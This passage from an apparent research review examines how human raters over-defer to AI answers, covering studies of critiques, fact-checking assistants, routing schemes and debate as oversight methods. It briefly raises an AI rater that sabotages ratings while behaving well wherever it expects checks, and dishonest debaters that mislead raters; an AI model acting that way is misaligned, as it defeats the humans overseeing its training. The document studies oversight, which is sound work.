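3. Everyone questions GPT-3.5 in a chat. The instructions suggest techniques such as asking for specific facts first, or resetting the chat and asking again.
4. The person gives a final probability.

The researchers recorded the model's answers beforehand and chose each person's four questions so that exactly three of those answers were right.

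People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, a large improvement but still below the simple deference baseline of 75%. Their average belief in the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their log-odds for the answer rose by 1.51 when it was right, which would take someone from 50% to 82%, and by 0.80 when it was wrong, which would take someone from 50% to 69%. So people resisted wrong answers to some extent, but on average they still believed them more after the chat.

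The published counts imply that people caught 38% of the model's errors. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The answers they accepted were therefore right about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for all of the model's answers. Their judgments added some information, but not much for seven minutes of work per question.

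Even the 38% overstates what questioning can achieve. It includes the 20 cases in which the model itself argued for the right answer during the chat, and another 12 in which the person apparently chose the right answer by accident, already knew it, looked it up elsewhere or learned nothing useful from the model. In the other 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently mistaken or deceives people competently.

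Reading arguments for both answers made people follow the model's answer less. Their log-odds moved 1.07 towards it, compared with 1.60 for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also right more often on questions the model had got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

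The more deferential group did better by one measure, the Brier score of its final probabilities (0.329, compared with 0.376; lower is better), because people who are confident in a model that is right three times out of four will usually be right. A company that scored raters on calibration could therefore end up rewarding deference.

Half of the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on accuracy or on belief in the model's answer. But the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the person's style of questioning would become at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody earned it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a company paid raters for being right.

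### Checking the answer online

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions. They recruited 106 freelancers who had already done a short version of the task conscientiously. The freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, giving a probability at three points: before seeing the model's answer, after reading GPT-4's full written answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They recorded their screens and weren't allowed to use chatbots. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also got six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer.

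After about 16 hours of research each, people were right on 74% of the questions without the suggested questions and 73% with them. They would again have been right on 75% if they had accepted every AI answer.

Research helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. They moved towards GPT-4's answer by about 0.7 less, in log-odds, when it was wrong than when it was right, which is close to the gap in Study 1. But their confidence in wrong answers still rose when they read them, and rose again when they did research to check them.

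Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. It differs from automation bias because these people did look for other evidence, but they seem to have counted support for part of the answer as support for the whole. Recchia and colleagues also quote participants' notes that show another version of this. One person found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another couldn't work out a legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

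Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never seem to refute a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.83

So a careful rater's confidence should rise from 0.75 to 0.83 for 60% of wrong answers. But it should drop to zero for the other 40%, so their average confidence across all wrong answers would fall from 0.75 to 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50. In general, someone who weighs evidence correctly will on average become less confident in false claims. If average confidence in wrong answers rises, either people are misreading the evidence or the evidence on these particular questions is misleading.

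The second possibility is plausible, because a model may well get a question wrong for the same reason that websites do. The main evidence against it comes from only 10 people, who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but the best two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 got 36 questions right, so those two must have correctly answered at least seven and six of the 12 it missed. At least one non-expert with a search engine could therefore answer over half of the questions GPT-4 missed, unless that person already knew the answers.

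The spread of scores also suggests deference. The standard deviation of accuracy was 12 percentage points among people working alone, but only 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answer without the suggested research questions. If each person in the second group had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points by chance. The narrower spread means that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if most of them were following the same answers. The spread also narrows when some questions are harder for everybody, and the group of 10 was small and not part of the randomised experiment. Still, seeing the model's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

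The research questions didn't help. People who had them moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong. For each of the 12 wrong answers, a specialist judged what share of the six questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. The average was 39%, and still only 55% among the questions the model had marked as high priority.

Paying people for correct answers made little difference either. The first wave of 67 participants received $17.50 for each question they completed, right or wrong. The second wave of 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, or up to $675 on top of a base payment of $840. Accuracy among people without the suggested questions was 74% in both waves. People with the suggested questions did slightly worse in the first wave but not in the second. Confidence in wrong answers grew in both waves.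 The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the researchers changed the instructions at the same time. They also let the second wave spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did.

### What decides which mistake people make

The rater's own knowledge is probably the most important factor. Zhang's students gave advice about 6 percentage points more weight on topics they felt uncomfortable with. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people changed their answers less often when they were confident, and that experienced dermatologists did so less often than junior ones. The participants in Study 1 did barely better than chance on their own, so they had little knowledge to weigh against the model's answer. The rater's knowledge also affects whether following the AI is a good idea. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments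 from 2020 to 2023, which found that when people were better than the AI, the two together usually beat either alone. When the AI was better, people with its help usually did worse than the AI alone. Raters will be in this second situation more often as models improve.

How far people follow advice also depends on what they believe about the adviser, as shown by how the Osaka students treated linguists, ChatGPT and each other. Raters for an AI company are likely to think highly of the model, or at least to know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the AI was right most of the time. Knowing this gives people a good reason to accept a typical answer, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to reject.

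Finally, people need to be able to see the AI's errors. Zhang's students, who saw the correct answer each time, gave the adviser 5 to 6 percentage points more weight when its estimated accuracy, based on past answers, was 10 points higher. Landes and colleagues found that the quality of past advice had no effect, perhaps because a moral dilemma has no answer key and the later advice looked fine. Their participants did react when the advice itself was absurd. Written reasons can also help expose errors. In one of Zhang's exploratory analyses, students gave right advice more weight than wrong advice only when the advice came with a justification, although justifications didn't increase the weight of advice overall.

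On this account, people follow an AI too little when they know the subject and doubt the AI, and too much when they don't know the subject, have heard that the AI is good and can't see its mistakes. The raters whom companies most need to worry about are in the second situation. Applying these results to them still takes some guesswork:

- The models are old. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough for some people to catch it, and current models presumably do so less. Raters today may also have more experience of AI mistakes, which could make them warier.
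- Recchia and colleagues used only questions with two possible answers. A rater who reads a long response has more places to find an error, and can mark it as partly wrong.
- Most participants were students, crowd workers or freelancers judging subjects outside their expertise. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker among experts. The dermatologists certainly didn't defer much, but their AI gave only a position on a slider, without a page of plausible reasoning to go with it.

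## Which kinds of AI help leave the rater's judgment intact?

A company can't easily give its raters more subject knowledge, but it can choose what an AI shows them, when they see it, and which items they rate. The aim is to make raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not only to move their labels towards the AI's verdict.

### Critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had raters at OpenAI read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and list every flaw they could find. Half of the time, the raters also saw up to eight critiques by a language model and could adopt any with a click. Some of the summaries came from that model, and others from people, who had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of theirs.

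Raters with critiques found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. The person who had hidden the flaw judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% with critiques and 73% without). But raters with critiques made more criticisms, so the published figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Critiques also made raters harsher. Raters with critiques found a flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without them, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The hidden flaws show that some of this extra severity was deserved, but how much was deference to the critic is hard to tell because the experiment included no summaries known to be perfect.

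Most RLHF labels are choices between two responses, and there is less evidence that critiques make these choices more accurate. Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques on comparisons, using the pooled choices of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. This test may understate how much critiques help, since a rater who spots a flaw the five people missed would be marked wrong.

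McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of ChatGPT's Python code, a task closer to real training work, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, then used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than the contractors.

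Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they worked mostly as a filter, and some invented bugs got through. McAleese and colleagues don't know how many invented bugs are worth accepting for each extra real bug found, since they didn't train a model on the resulting labels. They warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels and make training worse.

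CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Where it flagged a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a rating that poor only 6% of the time. The critiques probably helped contractors see real errors. But the flagged answers probably contained more errors than the average "flawless" answer, and some contractors may have just believed the critic. Having another group rate the flagged answers without the critiques would show how much of the gap came from reading the critiques.

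An answer can be bad even if a model produces no good critiques of it. Saunders and colleagues found signs that a model can recognise a poor answer and still be unable to explain what is wrong with it. A rater who sees only weak objections may approve the answer with more confidence than before.

More recent AI critics have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of their points were unlike any the human reviewers made. AI reviewers also overlapped with each other more than human reviewers did (21.0% compared with 3.1%), so agreement among several AI critiques gives a rater less independent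 confirmation than it seems to.

Companies may not be using any of this AI help on a large scale. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier lab has been documented using this kind of oversight protocol in production. McAleese and colleagues were running an experiment, although they took their contractors and most of their data from ChatGPT's training pipeline.

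### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority view became the gold label. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result among the correctly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave this result.

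Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether an assistant could help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were. Overall, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people from Prolific working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right on only 60.5%, and a majority vote of the people was right on 71.3%.

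The raters were divided into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without assistance. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, from search results alone to the full analysis, and one saw a debate. Every assisted group was warned in the instructions that the information could be misleading.

To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences where the assistant's verdict was wrong. This allows for the fact that these sentences are harder for people too. The table gives three of the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences:

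| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is implied by the other figures in its row.) Raters shown both reasoning and a verdict gained the most when the assistant was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Overall, they did only slightly better than people working alone, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

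Adding the assistant's confidence score to this display didn't prevent over-reliance. The display described 65% as "low", so raters presumably saw "low" on all 280 sentences, but they still followed wrong verdicts. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone didn't cause statistically significant over-reliance, though raters were less accurate with it than without it on the sentences it got wrong.

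Only the search results with selected quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw them had to decide for themselves what the quotations showed. The quotations may also have been useful when the verdict was wrong, because an assistant can find the right source and then misread it. The display still wasn't neutral, because the assistant chose the quotations and they came from one of the attempts that had reached its final verdict.

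The overall benefit of the quotations is also less certain than the table suggests. The improvement over the unassisted group had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only significant one among the nine assisted groups. If no form of help had worked and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still have been about 19%.

The debate group saw two full analyses without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the assistant, but the debate also didn't help them when the assistant's usual verdict was right. They were right 64.9% of the time, significantly worse than the group with quotations but not significantly worse than people working alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as the next longest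 display. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Every form of help made raters slower, and they took longest with bare search results. Suggested labels may not save time either. The 410 annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster when they saw a language model's suggestions, although they felt more confident.

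Jain and colleagues also tested a bonus equal to the hourly rate for people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. It didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. People working alone improved from 61% to 67% on the sentences the assistant got wrong, so the bonus probably made them try harder. But people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

### What changed when raters had practised

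Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments, open to the same pool of raters. People working alone judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

Practice is the obvious explanation, since many of these people had done similar tasks for this team and others. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a company that tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps it could get worse labels than if it had removed the assistant after a few weeks.

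The raters were about 14 percentage points more accurate than the assistant on these sentences, but they didn't reliably ignore its wrong verdicts, and its help made them less accurate.

### Giving raters the items they are better at

The meta-analysis mentioned earlier puts figures on how much people gain or lose from an AI's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from its 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g:

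- People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64. There were signs of publication bias in these results, so the true figure may be lower.
- They did worse than the better of the two parties (person or AI) working alone, by 0.23.
- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

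In each of two tasks, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews went from 55% to 69%, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average. This fits the DeepMind results fairly well, because a display that helps when the AI is right and harms when it is wrong can easily have no overall effect. The practised raters in the DeepMind study are an exception to the main pattern, since they were better than the assistant but still lost accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also found a lot of unexplained variation between experiments, and few of the experiments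 can have involved a chatbot's fluent written arguments.

If people add most where they are better than the AI, a company can try to give them only those items. Jain and colleagues did this by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using human ratings for the rest. If q is the share of items that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those items and a is the assistant's accuracy on them, then

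gain over the assistant alone = q × (h − a)

People rated 280 of 1,918 sentences, so q = 0.146. Unassisted people add 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points, raising accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The last step probably overstates the effect of the quotations. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some participants had already practised. In the third wave, unassisted people reached 90.3% with the same method, and people with quotations reached 90.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the method may look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

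Routing protects raters' judgment on the items they see, but the company defers completely to the assistant on the other 85%. The published figures imply that the assistant made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so more than half never reached a person. Sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common these mistakes are.

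Routing also needs a confidence score that tracks the assistant's accuracy. It worked here because the assistant's accuracy fell as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell less.

### Keeping the two judgments separate

A company can also collect the person's judgment and the AI's without showing either to the other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple version of this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

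1. A person and an AI judge the item separately.
2. If they agree, their shared judgment is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's judgment, decides.

They simulated this procedure with over 41,000 decisions from existing datasets on ten tasks, including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared it with the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person for 22% to 49% of items.

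The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time, but the independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When wrong advice contradicted their judgment, people rejected it 80% of the time, while the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

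This is a problem if the AI in the tree is the overseen model, because its own vote counts towards approving its answer. Both people then have to spot the error for a wrong answer to be rejected. If each person independently catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of right answers, the tree catches only 36% of errors, although it also rejects just 4% of right answers. A company would do better to store the separate judgments and decide later how to combine them. The first person's judgment then still measures what people think without the AI, unlike a label from someone who has already seen its advice.

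*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested how a second opinion affects people's reliance on an AI's advice. In three experiments, a total of 1,280 people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI. In the first two, some of them also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and weren't significantly more accurate. In the first experiment they also took longer. It made no difference whether they were told the second opinion came from another person or another AI.

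In the third experiment, people could choose to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked over-relied on the AI less without ignoring more of its good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues tried to compare them with similar people in the control group, but those who asked may still have been more careful to begin with.

### Asking for the rater's answer first

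A company with only one rater per item can ask the rater for an answer before showing the AI's verdict. This gives the rater a reason to think about the question and provides the first answer needed to calculate a weight of advice or a switch fraction. Jain and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that this requirement can reduce over-reliance. According to Lu and colleagues, the drawback of such methods, known as cognitive forcing, is that people also ignore more good advice.

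Answering first helps most if the rater has some basis for the answer. The participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues also answered first, and this didn't stop them from becoming more confident in the model's wrong answers, but most of them knew too little about the questions to have much reason to defend their own view. (Since all of them answered first, the experiments can't show whether they would have deferred even more otherwise.)

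The main drawback is the extra time, because raters have to do the whole task without help, then read the AI's output and reconsider. For McAleese and colleagues' contractors, the unaided part took about 50 minutes, and a serious first answer would use up most of the time that a critique might have saved. If raters know they can revise their answer later, they may also click anything to get to the critique, which would make their first answer nearly meaningless. A company that wants to measure deference more than reduce it could ask for first answers on a random tenth of the items.

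Committing to an answer may change how far the rater moves. The life-expectancy experiments described earlier found that people stuck to a number because they believed it was theirs, even when it wasn't. A weight of advice measured this way could therefore be lower than in ordinary rating work, where people read the model's answer before forming an opinion.

To test this, a company could add a third group to the blind-arm comparison described earlier, in which raters accepted 70% of answers without a critique and 88% with one. Raters in the third group would answer first and then see the critique. If they accepted 78%, the critique would have raised acceptance by only 8 percentage points, compared with 18 in ordinary work. A company that measured the effect only in raters who answered first would miss over half of it.

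### When deferring is reasonable

A rater who defers may be making a sensible choice. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefits. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and ten minutes of checking would raise a rater's accuracy to 93%. At $20 an hour, the check costs $3.33. It is worth doing only if a right label is worth at least $3.33 / 0.03 = $111 more than a wrong one, and few companies can value an ordinary preference label that highly.

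Deference can also give the most accurate labels even if checking is free. Berger and colleagues calculate the accuracy of their tree as

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. In their hotel-review data, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives about 70% for the tree, while someone who accepted every verdict would be right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues note that when an AI is much more accurate than people, accepting its advice freely can beat their method, even for people who are poor at telling good advice from bad.

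This is a strong argument for using the AI's verdict but a weaker one for having the rater adopt it, because the company already has the verdict and can decide afterwards how much weight to give it. As the formula for the best weight showed, combining the verdict with a less accurate rater's judgment can still be better than using the verdict alone, but a rater who has deferred, however sensibly, has no separate judgment to contribute.

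The company's instructions and payments should therefore match what it wants from the rater. A rater who earns a bonus for accuracy and knows the assistant is usually right has good reason to copy it. If the company wants an independent view, it has to ask for one and not penalise raters whose honest judgments are less accurate than the assistant's.

Jain and colleagues also give reasons for keeping people involved after AI raters become more accurate. An AI rater may have weaknesses that the model it oversees could learn to exploit, and a sufficiently capable rater might sabotage the ratings deliberately. A good record on questions with known answers would be weak evidence against sabotage, since such a rater could behave well wherever it expected someone to check.

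## Does debate make raters less deferential?

Debate should make raters less deferential, because they have no single verdict to copy and each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### When the rater knows which side the model favours

This protection can disappear if the rater knows which answer the model would give outside the debate. Suppose the model is right on 75% of two-answer questions, and the side that argues better is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right.

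A rater who knows the model's answer should start at odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. If the other side argues better, that is evidence of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, against the model's answer, which isn't enough to overturn it. A sensible rater will therefore accept the model's answer every time. The labels will be right 75% of the time and catch none of the model's errors, the same as without a debate.

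A rater who doesn't know the model's answer will pick the side that argued better, and be right only 70% of the time. But this rater catches 70% of the model's errors, and the company can compare the rater's choices with the model's own answers:

- They agree on 60% of the questions, and there the model is right 0.525 / 0.6 = 87.5% of the time.
- They disagree on the other 40%, and there the model is right only 0.225 / 0.4 = 56% of the time.

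The second rater's labels are less accurate but far more useful. The company could also ask the first rater for probabilities instead of verdicts. A rater who reasoned this carefully would report either 87.5% or 56%, which conveys the same information as the second rater's labels. Real raters probably aren't this careful, so hiding the model's answer seems safer.

### Measuring deference in a debate

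The weight of advice is defined for a single piece of advice, so to measure deference in debates, researchers can instead ask for each rater's answer and confidence before and after the debate. The total change shows how much the debate influenced raters, and the number of reversals in each direction shows whether it made them more accurate. If 15% of raters go from wrong to right and 15% go from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 30% changed their minds.

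To measure whether raters lean towards the overseen model's opinion, which neither number does, the company can ask the model the same question outside the debate, hide its answer from the raters, and count how often they reach the same answer. As with critiques, the informative figure is how often raters agree with the model on questions it gets wrong, compared with a blind arm.

### Early experiments with human raters

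In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), raters answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Human debaters, many of them from a university debate team, had read the stories and could reveal short verified quotations. Raters were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In a consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was right half of the time. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced raters in 40% of cases.

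When GPT-4 replaced the human arguers, debate lost its advantage (raters were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). As a consultant, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Raters were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. In the regression described earlier, their answers depended on the truth with a weight of 0.61 and on the answer GPT-4 argued for with a weight of −0.13, so they leaned slightly against it. The corresponding weights for human consultants are about 0.48 and 0.28. A model that argues badly for answers it doesn't believe may also reveal in a debate which answer it believes. That helps the rater if the model is right, but if the model is mistaken, the weaker argument will be the one for the truth.

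Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of task. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human raters were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This result is encouraging for debate because training on raters' choices rewards persuasiveness.

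In both experiments the rater couldn't see the story, so a second debater was also a second source of evidence. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies to the rater failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Raters of ordinary model outputs can often see everything relevant but lack the knowledge to assess it, and a second debater may help less with that problem.

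### Easy and hard comparisons

Both experiments compared debate with assigned consultancy, where the researchers choose which side the consultant argues. Michael and colleagues used this design to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true outputs from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. The design also makes the comparison fair in one respect, since one side of a debate is always wrong.

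But assigned consultancy is easy to beat, because deference earns nothing in it. Suppose raters follow a consultant 80% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. In assigned consultancy they score 50%. In open consultancy, with a model that is right on 84% of the questions, the same raters score

0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 70%

and the simple deference baseline is 84%. If raters in a debate score 70%, debate looks 20 points better than the first baseline and no better than the second, although the raters' behaviour towards the consultant is identical in both.

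*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both baselines with AI models in place of human raters. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. In the consultancies where Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right on 84% of the questions without a hidden text or image, and the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

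Kenton and colleagues found that judges sided with the model's own answer less often in debates than in open consultancy. Judges in debates were somewhat less accurate when the model's answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and in several comparisons it was worse. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore reject debate, even though judges caught more of the model's errors with it.

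These judges saw ordinary debates that didn't show which side the model favoured, so the result doesn't cover raters who know. In the closest human evidence, Recchia and colleagues found that people who first read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's own answer when they later questioned the model.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did worse against a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than against one that had been assigned it. They suggest this is because a model makes its own mistakes on harder questions. Experiments that assign the wrong side, including both human experiments below, may therefore overstate how well raters would catch a model's real errors.

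### Raters who already have an opinion

The readers in Michael and colleagues' experiment had almost no prior opinion about the stories, but raters in real work often have opinions about what they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, who judged whether specific claims were true before and after talking to one or two copies of GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with assigned consultancy.

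We can calculate deference directly from the consultancy results. When the consultant argued against a person's first answer, the person switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. The switch fraction was 0.60. People switched more often when the consultant was right, but a lone consultant could still talk them out of a correct answer about half the time.

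Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used more recent models and less familiar subjects. Their analysis covers 507 human decisions about scientific and technological developments. One question asks whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or instead funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Each person went through these steps:

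1. The person chooses one of two general statements about the topic, e.g. that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist.
2. The person chooses between the two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The person reads a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questions a single copy that argues for an assigned statement.
4. The person chooses again and gives a new confidence.

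Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The reversals in the two studies are strikingly similar. The table shows them as a share of all sessions, with Rahman and colleagues' mainstream group in the first two rows:

| Study | Protocol | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Changed their answer |
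|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 8.6% | 15.5% | 24.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% | 38.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 4.3% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 22.5% | 20.0% | 42.5% |

Consultancy corrected about as many wrong answers as debate did, but it also led far more people to abandon right ones. Debate's advantage in these groups came almost entirely from helping people keep correct opinions, which a company needs raters to do when the model is wrong. The pattern was weaker in Rahman and colleagues' sceptical group, where the two protocols didn't differ significantly.

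Consultancy also raised confidence the most. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate, though only the debate group became more accurate.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because that group happened to start well below 50% and had more room to improve. Another 232 people, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, gained less. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is a clear improvement, though about four in ten people were still wrong after reading a full debate.

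Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of raters do better. They sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the votes of confident people. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, they were right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after.

Much of this larger gain comes from majority voting, which amplifies whichever way individuals lean. If three people judge independently and each person's chance of being right rises from 48.5% to 58.6%, the chance that their majority is right rises from 48% to 63%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it), so it seems better to collect separate votes.

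Not every debate helps, as Jain and colleagues' experiment with fact-checking showed.

### Following the better speaker

A rater who has no single verdict to copy and can't assess the arguments must choose on some other basis. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation affects the choice. They wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at known human biases, and the truthful and false sides did so equally often. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for being right.

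The rhetoric moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Accuracy was therefore about 17 points higher when the truthful side used it than when the false side did. None of the four types of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect by itself, and their estimates were too similar and uncertain to rank.

The effect on raters could be smaller or larger than 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win over human raters, and training might make their rhetoric more effective. People were right only about half of the time overall, which suggests that the arguments gave them little useful evidence. Presentation probably matters less where the evidence is clearer.

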